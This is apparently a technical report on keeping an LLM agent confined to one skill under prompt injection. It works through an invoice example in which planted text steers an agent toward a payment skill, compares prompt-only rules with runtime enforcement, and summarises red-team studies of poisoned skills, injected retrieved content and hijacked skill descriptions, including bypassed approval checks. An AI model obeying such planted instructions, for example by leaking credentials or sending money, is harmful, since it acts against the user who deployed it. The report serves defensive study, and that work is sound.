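# Enforcing a single active skill in LLM agents under prompt injection

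## What a skill is, and what it means to allow only one

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, use software tools for tasks such as reading files, searching the web, sending email and moving money. Many agents now come with skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts and data. The agent loads a skill for one kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form, and may have dozens installed. It may also read documents written by strangers, who can plant text in them hoping the model will treat it as an order. This attack is called prompt injection. This report concerns the narrower case in which planted text tries to move an agent from the skill its user gave it to another. To forbid this, a developer can put the rule in the model's instructions or build it into the software around the model.

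### The agent loop

That surrounding software, called the runtime or harness, carries out all of the agent's actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and other agents work similarly. The runtime builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model produces either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. The runtime executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call. The text available to the model at a given moment is its context, and tool results stay there until the runtime shortens the history to save space.

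A model never accesses a file or a bank account directly. It outputs a request, and ordinary code can intervene before the request is executed. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes hooks that let developers intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. When the runtime denies a call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

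### SKILL.md and its three stages

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The standard takes only a few minutes to read, and Willison called it "heavily under-specified" when it came out (*Agent Skills*, 2025).

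Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory containing at least a SKILL.md file. The file opens with a header that must give a name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what the skill does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The instructions follow the header in free prose. The directory may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

The runtime loads skills in stages. At startup it puts only each skill's name and description into the context, using about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the agent uses a skill, the whole of SKILL.md is added, ideally under 5,000 tokens. Other files are added only if the task needs them. In the PDF example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the context starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the skills'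 names and descriptions, and the user's message. Anthropic's model Claude issues a command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, then reads a second file it refers to, about filling in forms, before starting the task. The agent can also run a script in the skill's folder without loading its code, so that only the output enters the context.

Activation is the middle stage, which puts a skill's full instructions into the context and, in some runtimes, also changes the agent's permissions. According to the Agent Skills integration guide, the model triggers activation in most implementations by using the descriptions to select whichever skill looks relevant. Users can also activate a skill directly, usually by typing a command that the runtime intercepts. Li and colleagues write the model-driven version as a function. For a user's request $q$ and a skill's name and description $m_i$, the relevance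 $r(q, m_i)$ is 1 if the model judges that the skill applies and 0 if not. The agent loads every skill with a relevance of 1, so this definition allows several skills to be loaded at once.

The format also has no way to deactivate a skill, so skills accumulate in the context by default. The guide's five steps run from finding skills to managing them in the context, and none of them unloads one. Agent Skills advises developers to exempt skill text from trimming when a conversation gets long, because an agent that loses its instructions halfway gets worse at the job without any visible error.

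Activating a skill does not restrict the agent to that skill's tools. The header has an optional, experimental field called allowed-tools, but this field lists pre-approved tools, which the agent may use without asking the user. It does not remove any other tools. Li and colleagues write $\mathcal{A}$ for everything the agent can do and $\mathcal{D}_i$ for what skill $i$ declares. They point out that the skill can direct the agent to do anything in $\mathcal{A}$, because the standard does not require any runtime to enforce $\mathcal{D}_i$.

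*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates instructions from authority for the same reason. It calls a skill available when it is stored somewhere the system can inspect, selectable when the runtime exposes it for selection, and active when its guidance is in the run. Permission to act is separate, since an agent can have it with no skill active, and a skill's pre-approval can lapse at the end of a turn while its instructions stay in the context.

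### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection the attacker is the user, typing to the model. In indirect injection the attacker is a third party who plants the text in something the system will read later, such as a web page or an email. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the user, and that a hijacked agent may do the attacker's task instead of the user's or in addition to it. (The "in addition" case is nastier, since the user gets the expected result and has no reason to look further.)

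Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers largely solved this by sending the command and the typed-in value separately, so that the database cannot interpret the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there may be no equivalent fix for LLMs. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as tokens in one stream, and only predicts the next token. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, regardless of what the model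 has read.

Developers label the parts of the stream with tags that mark which text came from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own reasoning. The tags are supposed to settle how much authority each part has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags affect the model's internal activations. They trained classifiers on those activations, using identical text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation in which every line carried the user tag. The classifiers still scored passages written in the style of the model's reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

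Still, agents do not obey everything they read. In one of the paper's tests, with a command planted in a web page, ordinary injections worked 26% of the time on one model and 0 to 2% of the time on the others. But a low rate applies only to the attacks that were tested. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

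### An invoice that asks for a payment

An agent in a company's accounts office might have two skills installed. The invoice-summary skill explains how to open an invoice and write a short note with the supplier, the amount and the due date. It needs one tool for reading files and another for saving the note. The payment skill explains how to prepare and send a bank transfer, and it needs a payment tool. A clerk asks the agent to summarize an invoice from outside the company. An attacker has hidden text in the invoice, perhaps in white type on a white page, to instruct the agent to use the payment skill to send money to an account the attacker controls.

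If the attack works, people would say that the agent "switched skills". That could mean at least four things:

1. The agent loads the payment skill's instructions. If it has to go through a dedicated activation tool, the runtime gets a request that it can log or refuse. If the model loads skills by opening files, activation looks like any other file read, and removing the payment skill from the catalogue does not by itself stop the model from opening the file at a path that the invoice supplies.
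2. The agent calls the payment tool. It may not need the skill for that, because a common design puts every tool in one flat list from the start. Other designs tie the two together. Solace's *Skills* describes bundles in which tools can come along with the instructions. In Skilder, a system described by Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, skills and their tools come in packages called roles, and the server refuses any tool outside the roles that the agent has loaded.
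3. The agent follows a payment procedure without loading anything. A capable model knows roughly how to pay a bill, and the planted passage can spell out the rest. The runtime's log would show invoice-summary active from start to finish. (The log can mislead in the other direction too: as Xia and colleagues point out, loading a skill does not show that the agent followed it.)
4. A different agent does the work. Some runtimes can run a skill in a subagent, a separate session that returns only a summary to the main conversation. The accounts agent could hand over the job of paying and never change its own skill.

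The term "skill switch" is best reserved for a change of the active skill during a task, whether the user authorised it or an attacker induced it. Only the loading case clearly fits this definition, but a tool call can transfer the money in all four cases. An experiment that counts only activations may therefore miss a theft, while counting only payments may miss a switch that didn't lead to one.

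### One at a time, or one per task

Single-skill activation is the rule that at most one skill is active. The rule can apply to any given moment or to a whole task, and the outcome in the invoice example depends on which is meant.

If the rule only forbids having two skills active at the same time, the agent can read the invoice under invoice-summary, drop that skill, take up payment and send the money without breaking the rule. This looser rule can prevent combinations, such as one skill reading confidential files while another sends email, but only if the runtime withdraws the old skill's permissions. Even then, the text the agent read under the old skill stays in the context. Stettler and colleagues describe access in Skilder as "one role at a time", but when the agent learns a second role, the first role's tools remain available. Their design also has a stricter layer, an authorization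 scope that is fixed when the session starts and determines which roles the session can ever learn. A scope containing only one role, with only one skill, would limit the agent to that skill for the whole session.

The stricter rule fixes the skill when the task begins and keeps it until the task ends. It works only if an attacker can't influence what counts as a task. If the model can declare the summary finished and start a new task, an attacker can use text in the invoice to make it do so, and the stricter rule then protects no better than the looser one. The boundary therefore has to come from outside the model, for instance from a new request by the clerk. The drawback is that a clerk who wants the invoice summarised and then paid has to make two requests.

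### The same invoice under a prompt rule and under a runtime rule

A prompt-only scope is a limit that the developer states in the prompt and nothing else enforces. Here the developer would use the system prompt to instruct the agent to use only the invoice-summary skill for this task. The payment skill would stay in the catalogue, and the agent could still call the payment tool.

1. The runtime sends the model the rule, the catalogue, the tool list and the clerk's request.
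2. The model asks for the invoice-summary skill, and the runtime loads it.
3. The model asks to read the invoice. The runtime returns its text, planted passage included.
4. The context now contains the developer's rule and the attacker's request, both as text, and the model outputs its next step.
5. If that step is the summary, the rule held. If it is a request for the payment skill, the runtime carries it out, since nothing in its code forbids it, and the transfer can go through in the same way.

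Runtime enforcement is a limit that code outside the model applies whatever the model outputs.

1. The clerk starts the task with the invoice-summary skill. The runtime records this as the task's only skill and withholds the payment skill and the payment tool.
2. The model reads the invoice, and the planted passage enters the context exactly as before.
3. The model may be just as thoroughly fooled, and ask for the payment skill or the payment tool anyway.
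4. The runtime compares the request with its record, refuses it and returns a rejection message.
5. The model writes the summary, or reports a problem, or tries another way.

The value of the runtime rule depends a lot on what "another way" includes. If the agent also has a general command line, and the bank credentials are on the same machine, it can reach the bank without the payment tool. This is ambient authority, power that a skill has only because the agent running it has it. Xia and colleagues found such a gap when they applied their design checks to two existing systems, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, where a command-line route bypassed the rules on file tools. A subagent that starts with fresh permissions would be another gap.

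Neither version of the rule addresses in-scope misuse, where an attack uses only what the active skill is allowed to do. The attacker could use the planted passage to tell the agent to put the attacker's account number in the summary, without invoking the payment skill. The invoice-summary skill is meant to read invoices and write summaries, so the runtime would not block either step. A clerk who trusts the summary would then pay the attacker.

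## How current agent products activate and limit skills

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has most of the controls a developer would need to enforce the invoice rule in code. It can hide a skill from the model, block it from loading, and remove a tool. But by default the model can load almost any installed skill at any time, and no setting limits it to one active skill. OpenAI documents fewer controls for Codex.

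### Claude Code keeps the text and drops the permissions

When the user or the model activates a skill in Claude Code, the runtime adds the text of SKILL.md to the conversation as a single message, which stays there on later turns. However, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, a skill's allowed-tools line pre-approves tools only until the user sends the next message. Invoking the skill again renews the approval for that turn.

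This expiry gives limited protection against planted text. In the invoice example, the agent loads the skill, opens the invoice and reads the attacker's instruction within one turn, before the clerk types anything else, so the approval is still active when the attack happens.

Skill text leaves the context only when space runs short. When Claude Code summarizes a long conversation, it restores the latest copy of each skill, starting with the most recently invoked. It keeps the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total, so five long skills can remain in context. If planted text had just induced the agent to load the payment skill, Claude Code would restore that skill first.

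In Claude Code, as in the standard, the `allowed-tools` field only pre-approves the tools it lists, and unlisted tools stay under the user's ordinary permission settings. An invoice-summary skill that lists only a file reader and a file writer therefore does not prevent the agent from making a payment. At best, the clerk sees a prompt asking whether to approve the payment.

The skill's author writes this list, so the author can give the skill broad access. In July 2026, Claude Code still applied the list in a project's skills only after the user had accepted a dialog about trusting the folder. By October, it applied the list without that condition, even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user had never trusted. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore the list in personal and project skills through a setting that its users can't override.

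A different field, disallowed-tools, does restrict the agent at runtime. It removes the listed tools from the model's pool until the user's next message. In May 2026 Anthropic was still telling skill authors to block tools with deny rules in the permission settings, but by July it had added this field. If invoice-summary listed the payment tool, the transfer should fail even if the agent later loaded the payment skill in the same turn, assuming that the payment skill's own pre-approval can't bring the tool back. The skill's author still has to think of every tool worth removing, including a command line that could reach the bank.

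An author might also try listing the Skill tool, which the model uses to load skills. Read literally, the documentation implies that this would prevent the model from activating a second skill for the rest of the turn. Anthropic doesn't describe this use, and the restriction would still end when the clerk sends the next message.

### Who can load the next skill

Claude Code supports using several skills together. A user at the terminal can put up to six skill names at the start of a message, and the runtime loads them all. In a non-interactive run, it loads only the first and treats the rest of the line as that skill's arguments. The model can also add more skills on its own during the task.

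A skill's author can prevent the model from activating the skill by setting `disable-model-invocation` to true. Anthropic recommends this for skills with side effects, such as deploying software or sending messages. Claude Code then leaves the skill's description out of the context and blocks any attempt by the model to invoke it. It also instructs the model not to reproduce the skill's steps by other means, but only the prompt conveys this instruction, and no code enforces it. If the agent already knows how to pay a bill and has the payment tool, the instruction is the only part of this setting that could stop it from paying.

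Users and organisations can apply similar limits through permission rules, without editing the skill. A rule of the form Skill(name) allows or denies one skill, and denying the Skill tool itself disables all skills. A clerk's employer could therefore deny every installed skill except invoice-summary. But new skills can become available during a session, and a deny list written earlier may not cover them. Skills stored in a project's subfolder become available the first time the agent reads or edits a file there, and Claude Code also picks up skills newly saved to the folders it watches.

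Hooks, which can block a tool call before it runs, could close that gap. In *Authoring Agent Skills*, Destefanis (2026) sorts the ways of steering an agent by who decides that each one runs and what it guarantees. The model may read a skill's instructions, put them off or skip them. The runtime triggers a hook at a fixed event regardless of what the model decides. A developer could write one that records the first skill loaded and refuses all later requests for another. Claude Code would then have single-skill activation, but only because the developer had built it. (Hooks can also sit in a skill's own header, in which case they start when the skill is invoked and run until the session ends. They outlast the skill's permissions.)

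The `context: fork` setting runs a skill in a new subagent, which gets the skill's text as its prompt and doesn't see the earlier conversation. The type of subagent determines its model, tools and permissions, and the built-in Explore type has read-only tools. If invoice-summary ran this way, the subagent could read the malicious invoice but would have no payment tool to misuse. However, its summary, which might include the attacker's instruction, would return to the main conversation, where the agent still has all its skills. Developers also can't count on the setting outside Claude Code, because the open standard's header fields don't include it, although Li and colleagues list it as part of the standard.

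These controls determine which skills may load and which tools remain available, but none of them limits an agent to one skill at a time or one skill per task. In Claude Code, loading one skill never causes another to unload.

### A session with one permitted skill

The closest documented equivalent is in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents on the same runtime. A developer can pass a list of skill names when starting a session. As Anthropic described it in November 2026, the model doesn't see unlisted skills, and the Skill tool rejects any request for one. If the list contains only invoice-summary, the model can invoke only that skill for the whole session. The developer sets the list before the agent has read anything, so text in an invoice can't change it.

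Anthropic documents two ways around the list. Files for skills not on the list stay on disk, where the agent can open them with its file reader or from a command line. A prompt that begins with a slash and a skill's name also runs that skill, even when the list omits it. This second route is harmless if only the clerk writes prompts, but an application that forwards incoming emails to the agent as prompts would apparently let the sender of an email choose the skill.

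More importantly, the list has no effect on tools. Skills in the SDK run with whatever tools the session has, so an agent limited to invoice-summary can still call a payment tool if the developer left one in the session. To enforce the invoice rule from the previous section, a developer would have to list only invoice-summary, withhold the payment tool and the command line, and block the file reader from the payment skill's folder. This seems feasible, but it takes four decisions instead of one, and missing one produces no error.

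Qoder, another coding agent, has a similar control in its SDK. According to its documentation, a list of skill names serves as the allowlist for the main session, and each name also becomes a Skill(name) permission rule. A developer can also preload skills for a single subagent, and these apply only to that subagent. A developer could therefore give the payment skill to a payment subagent but not to the agent that reads invoices.

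### Different readings of allowed-tools

The Agent Skills standard sets no rule about how many skills may be active, and it warns that support for its allowed-tools field may vary between agents. Willison cited that field as one example in his complaint about the standard.

Support for the field used to differ even between Anthropic's own products. In October 2025, Anthropic documented it as working only in Claude Code's command-line program and having no effect through the SDK, and the wording was unchanged in March 2026. Li and colleagues cite this difference to argue that neither a user nor an auditor can rely on what a skill declares. By November, the difference was gone, and the field pre-approved tools in SDK sessions too. Their argument still mostly holds, because users of either product may wrongly assume that the field limits a skill to the tools it pre-approves.

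Other agents handle the same line in SKILL.md differently. Codex ignores it, according to the *Codex Skill API Contract*, which the third-party project AgentOps wrote in April 2026. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 11 open-source agents and found two other approaches. Qwen Code passes the line's entries to its permission manager as rules for automatic approval. Pochi returns them as a restriction along with the skill's instructions, but it is unclear whether any code enforces the restriction.

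If runtimes treated the tool list as a strict limit, about seven skills in eight would have no list to enforce, and many of the others would probably break. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools. According to an analysis in which a language model read each skill's whole folder, 59% of those 770 declared less than their files could do. The tool list also has no way to express access to passwords or other credentials.

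Pre-approval acts somewhat like a limit in one configuration. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added a Claude Code setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. With this setting on, a payment tool that normally needs approval would run only if something had pre-approved it. However, the payment skill's own allowed-tools line could pre-approve it. Security would then depend on whether planted text can get the payment skill loaded, so the setting would need to be combined with a limit on skills.

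### Codex and Agent Zero

Codex activates skills in much the same way as Claude Code. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation from May 2026, a user can name a skill in the prompt, or Codex can choose one whose description matches the task. A skill's author can turn off automatic selection by setting allow_implicit_invocation to false, and a user can disable a skill by editing the configuration file and restarting Codex. A skill may also declare tools that it depends on, but this declaration does not specify which tools the skill must not have. OpenAI describes no header field that removes tools and no step that unloads a skill.

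Agent Zero, one of the open-source agents that Wang and colleagues inspected, does more to keep skills loaded. It stores a loaded skill's name for the whole chat and restores the skill's instructions if they drop out of the context.

| Runtime | Who can activate a skill | What happens to tools | Do skills accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User or model, with settings to exclude either | A skill can pre-approve or remove tools until the user's next message | Yes, until space runs short |
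| Claude Agent SDK | Model, within an optional list; commands bypass the list | The session's tools stay; a skill can pre-approve some | Yes, if the list allows several |
| Codex | User or model; an author can turn off the model's route | A skill can declare tools it needs; no restriction documented | No unloading step documented |
| Agent Zero | Model, through a tool that lists and loads skills | No configurable approval layer in the mode tested | Yes, for the whole chat |

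### Activation changes how an agent treats text

In most of these products, activating a skill adds text to the context but doesn't remove any tools. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that activation still matters for security.

The researchers built a testing system that wrote skills containing a harmful instruction and a unique marker string, installed each one in an agent and ran it. They counted a vulnerability only if the marker reached a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, by a code path they had identified beforehand, and there was visible harm. They found 104 vulnerabilities across the 11 agents. They then removed each skill's header and sent the remaining text as an ordinary user message, with no skill installed. Only 33 of the 104 attacks (32%) worked again. In Cline, 2 of 7 worked, and in OpenClaw, which had the most vulnerabilities, 1 of 24 did.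 The change had much less effect in Pochi, where 9 of 13 worked.

The agents' source code suggests why. OpenClaw lists its skills in a section of the system prompt labeled mandatory, which instructs the model to check the list before replying and to read and follow any skill that matches. Kimi Code CLI wraps a skill's text in a block that marks it as a loaded skill, then starts the turn with an instruction to follow it. DB-GPT makes the skill's text part of the agent's own configured prompt. The same text sent as a chat message gets no such framing or instructions. The run records support this explanation. When an attack failed as a message, the agent had usually taken another route or passed different arguments rather than explicitly refusing.

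The size of the drop deserves some caution. The 104 attacks were chosen because each had already succeeded as a skill, sometimes after several rounds of revision. Agents vary from run to run, so some of those attacks would have failed on a second try in any form. For a rough estimate of how many, the researchers' separate test of 89 of the attacks is useful. They reran these as installed skills under stricter approval settings, which visibly blocked 40, and 18 of the other 49 failed anyway. If over a third of attacks fail on a rerun for no visible reason, chance could explain a good part of the drop from 104 to 33, though probably not all of it. The strict counting rule may also have enlarged the drop, because an attack that did the same harm by a different code path would count as a failure. Every agent ran on the same model, deepseek-v4-flash.

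Wang and colleagues also assume a different attacker, one whose malicious skill the user has already installed. In the invoice example, the company's payment skill is honest, and the attacker controls only some text in an invoice. In both cases, activation gives weight to whatever the skill contains. If the planted text gets the payment skill loaded, the agent's own runtime presents it with a payment procedure to follow. It therefore seems worth blocking the activation as well as the payment tool.

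### Documented controls that didn't work

Product documentation can show which controls a developer meant to provide, but not whether the code applies them on every route or how the agent behaves under attack.

Kimi Code CLI lets users configure rules that deny the shell, file writing and file editing. Wang and colleagues found that the program doesn't load these rules when it starts, so its permission check runs against an empty list and the rules give no protection, even when set correctly. With the rules configured, 6 of 12 attacks still worked.

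OpenClaw did worse, with 22 of 24 attacks getting past its strictest approval settings. In 3 of these cases, the ordinary local route for running commands skipped the approval check. In the other 19, the check worked as designed, but it covered only commands, not the tools for reading and writing files. In Hermes Agent, a rule that denied everything blocked the terminal tool but not the separate shell that the file-search tool starts.

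Across the eight agents with configurable approvals, 31 of the 89 attacks survived. But none of the 26 attacks on OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe did, so these controls can work when the code checks them on the relevant routes.

The tests did not include Claude Code, Codex or Qoder. Claude Code has had at least two bugs of this general kind, both since fixed. In one, recorded in Anthropic's release notes, a skill's allowed-tools line could bypass an organisation's rule to ask the user first. In the other, a rule denying a skill by its short name failed to block a skill of that name in a subfolder.

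## Attack experiments on whether injected text can change an agent's skill

An attacker who plants text in retrieved content can get an agent to use a second installed skill for the attacker's purposes. In the experiment closest to the invoice example, this happened in 2 to 7 of 12 runs, depending on the model and the pair of skills. Other researchers have put attack text in a skill's instructions, or in the short descriptions that a model reads before it chooses a skill. Those experiments are larger and their success rates are mostly higher, but in them the attacker already controls text in a skill that the user has installed.

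### Text in content the agent retrieves

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes the weakness that makes this attack possible: a skill's output enters the same context that the model reads when choosing the next skill. If an invoice contains an instruction, the model reads it just before choosing its next step. According to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, fetch untrusted third-party content, which an attacker can poison without changing the skill.

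Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, tried the attack on real skills. They scanned 1,587 skills from the most popular GitHub repositories that include them, looking for pairs of non-malicious skills that become dangerous when an agent has both. They found two such pairs and attacked each in a sandbox, with 12 runs per pair on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and 12 on agents running the Chinese model GLM-5.

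One pair consisted of a skill that searches records of the agent's past sessions and a skill that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Different people wrote them, and neither mentions the other. The researchers prepared a stored session that held a fake billing key and in which an agent had fetched a GitHub issue containing a hidden instruction. When the agent under test looked up the session, the key and the hidden instruction both entered its context. In 10 of 12 runs, GPT-5.2-Codex recognised the injection, refused to follow it and told the user. In the other 2, it made an unauthorised Slack request. GLM-5 followed the instruction in 7 of 12 runs.

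The other pair combined a skill that monitors news feeds with a diagnostic skill that has access to a login token. A feed item contained an instruction to run the diagnostic on the attacker's address. Gandhi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a fake token reached that address, which happened in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5. GPT-5.2-Codex had caught most of the Slack attacks but did little better than GLM-5 here, perhaps because running a diagnostic on an address looks more routine than sending a key to a stranger.

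A result of 2 in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The researchers had also pre-approved shell commands for the Slack test, so nobody had a chance to stop the request. They ran that test without the hidden text as well, but don't report the results. This probably matters little, because an agent is unlikely to do what the attacker wanted without having read the instruction.

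A larger experiment suggests that the attacker doesn't need to know which skills are installed. In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 380 professional tasks and injected extra instructions that read like ordinary business steps, such as compiling some settings into a report and sending it to an outside team. The instructions named no skills, so the agent had to match each step to a skill itself, and it often did. The researchers counted a full chain only when the agent used three skills in sequence and passed the same sensitive data from one to the next. GPT-5.4 formed such chains in 13.4% of runs on the OpenClaw agent and roughly twice as often, in 25.8% of runs, on Nanobot. DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot had the highest rate, at 64.1%. The agents completed the harmful last step in 12% to 46% of runs across the same combinations of model and agent.

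These percentages are hard to apply to the invoice. In the one case Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the injected text came from a web search result. They don't say whether it did in the other tasks, where the agent may have had better reason to treat the text as part of its assignment. They also report no chain rate for the same tasks without injected text, and the tasks needed several skills anyway. Still, a filter that searches incoming documents for the names of installed skills would have missed all of these instructions.

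Li and colleagues credit the SKILL-INJECT benchmark with another demonstration that retrieved content can take an agent outside a skill's declared scope. But the attacks in that benchmark are in the skill's own files, which is a different problem.

### Text in a skill's instructions

Everything in SKILL.md is supposed to be an instruction, so an attacker who can edit a skill doesn't have to disguise an instruction as data. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, showed how little effort this takes. They took Anthropic's published skill for editing PowerPoint files and added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script actually uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

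They then asked Claude Code to change a slide. When it requested permission to run Python commands, they chose the option to allow this and not be asked again. That approval also covered the malicious script, so Claude Code uploaded the file without another prompt and reported that it had made a backup. On Claude's web interface, the upload failed because the runtime restricted outgoing network traffic. The researchers then had the skill put a link in Claude's answer that contained a password from the presentation. Opening the link would leak the password. The researchers only demonstrated the attack and gave no count of how often it failed.

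The agent stayed in the PowerPoint skill throughout these attacks, so a rule allowing only one active skill would not have affected them. The network restriction, which was unrelated to skills, did force the attackers to find another method.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark, *SKILL-INJECT*, with 23 skills and 202 pairings of an attack with a user's task. They ran it on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each with several of its maker's models. In 76 pairings the added instruction was plainly harmful, such as to delete the user's files or encrypt them for ransom. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out that instruction. Single-run success rates ranged from 35.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and the rate for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 was 41.5%. Attacks worked more often when the harmful part was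 in a separate script (62.8% against 53.7% on average). In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it.

The other 126 pairings bear more directly on whether a written rule can confine an agent. They use instructions that could be legitimate or harmful depending on company policy, such as sending a copy of each document to a central server. The researchers ran each pairing with no policy, with a system prompt that authorised the action, and with a system prompt that warned against it. Averaged over three models, the agents carried out the instruction in 46.8% of runs with no policy, 43.1% with authorisation and 26.1% with the warning. The warning therefore had some effect, but the rate was only 17 percentage points lower than with authorisation. A prompt-only rule against using other skills would fail often if it worked about this well.

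It is uncertain whether a rule that limits the agent to one named skill would work about this well. Such a rule is simpler than a policy about approved servers, and a model might follow it more reliably. Text in a skill also seems to carry more weight than text in a web page. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, most attacks stopped working once the same text arrived as an ordinary message. In the ClawSafety benchmark, as summarized in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), attack text succeeded most often when it was placed in skill files, averaging 69.4% across models. Results from poisoned skills are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will treat a poisoned invoice, and probably overstate the danger.

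### Text in the descriptions that steer selection

The description in a skill's header reaches the model before the user makes a request. Li and colleagues point out that header text can influence an agent even if it never activates the skill, so a reviewer who reads the instructions closely but skims the header is giving less attention to the more consequential part.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment on skill descriptions, in *Convergent Detour Hijacking*. They assume an attacker who publishes one skill and then has no further contact with the victim. The skill's description presents it as a coordinator for a certain type of work, and its instructions send the agent through extra checks that call on other, legitimate skills before it returns to the user's task. The user still gets the right answer, but the agent does more work and costs more to run.

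The researchers installed a coordinator alongside the 53 skills that come with OpenClaw. They used 45 practice tasks to help write the coordinators' descriptions, then ran 491 other tasks on six models, once with the coordinator and once without. The agent loaded the coordinator in 78.0% of tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 96.6% with MiniMax-M3, with the other four models in between. Task completion changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. On tasks where the agent loaded the coordinator and finished in both runs, it used 50% to 81% more tokens with the coordinator than without.

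For a full success, the agent had to do all of the following:

- load the coordinator
- keep every skill that it had used in the clean run
- add at least one other honest skill
- complete the task in both runs

By this definition the attack succeeded in 70.8% to 80.5% of the tasks that the agent could complete without the coordinator.

Liu and colleagues repeated 89 of the tasks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with altered versions of the skill to separate the effects of its description and its instructions. The complete coordinator loaded in 70 tasks and added an average of 2.01 skill calls per task. With the same description but neutral instructions, it again loaded in 70 tasks but added only 0.22 calls. With the original instructions but a bland description, it loaded in 3 tasks. The description therefore gets the skill loaded, and the instructions then lead the agent to call other skills.

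The bland version added 1.08 calls per task, or about 96 in total, even though the agent loaded it only three times. Each load would have to account for about 32 extra calls, which seems implausible because the instructions limit the detour. Some of the increase probably comes from ordinary variation between runs. That variation would also inflate the main success rate, since an agent that happens to use one more skill in the second run meets part of the definition of success. Comparing two clean runs would have shown how often this happens.

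The agent also loaded the coordinators less often on tasks from outside the project. Three experienced OpenClaw users who had no part in designing the attack wrote 30 new tasks, and the agent loaded the coordinator in 10 of them. That rate is still high for an unneeded skill, but it is far below the same model's 80% on the benchmark.

If a developer lets the model choose the single active skill, an attacker could try to get a malicious skill chosen by giving it a persuasive description. If that worked, the runtime would enforce the wrong skill. This experiment doesn't show that its coordinators would be chosen over honest skills, because they were meant to be loaded alongside them. A clerk who selects invoice-summary by name avoids this risk because the model doesn't make the choice.

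Descriptions can also make an agent more likely to follow the instructions that come after them. In SKILL-INJECT, Schmotz and colleagues added one sentence to the description of an already poisoned skill. The average rate at which three models carried out the harmful or disputed instruction rose from 38.7% to 52.8%, although the paper's text gives a smaller increase. With a warning in the system prompt, the rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, which cancelled most of the warning's benefit.

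### How close these experiments come to a direct test

A direct test of the invoice attack would start with one honest skill active and another installed. The attacker's text would appear only in a tool result. The researchers would record skill activations separately from any resulting harm, run the same task without the attacker's text, and repeat everything with a prompt rule against using a second skill.

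None of the experiments above does all of this. Gandhi and colleagues come closest, because their attacker controls only retrieved content and neither skill is malicious. But they measured the harmful effect rather than skill activation. The agent did invoke the diagnostic skill in the token test, but in the Slack test an agent with a command line might have posted the message without loading the Slack skill. They also describe no rule confining the agent to one skill, so their results apply to an unrestricted agent and don't show how much a prompt-only limit would have helped.

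Two other types of measurement can fill part of the gap. Some experiments check whether a model requests a tool outside the set its task allows. This measures harm well but can miss a skill switch. Other experiments check skill routing, meaning which skills a model picks from a list of descriptions, without letting it act on the choice.

The coordinator study gives a reason to distrust routing tests, although they look like the better substitute for activation. Liu and colleagues also showed four of their models the full list of skills and asked only which ones each task needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the coordinator in 14.2% of tasks but loaded it in 80.0% when running as an agent. The researchers had expected the agent rate to be lower, since a working agent may answer from its own knowledge and load nothing. A low rate in a routing test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ignore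 a misleading skill in practice.

### The case for relying on the model

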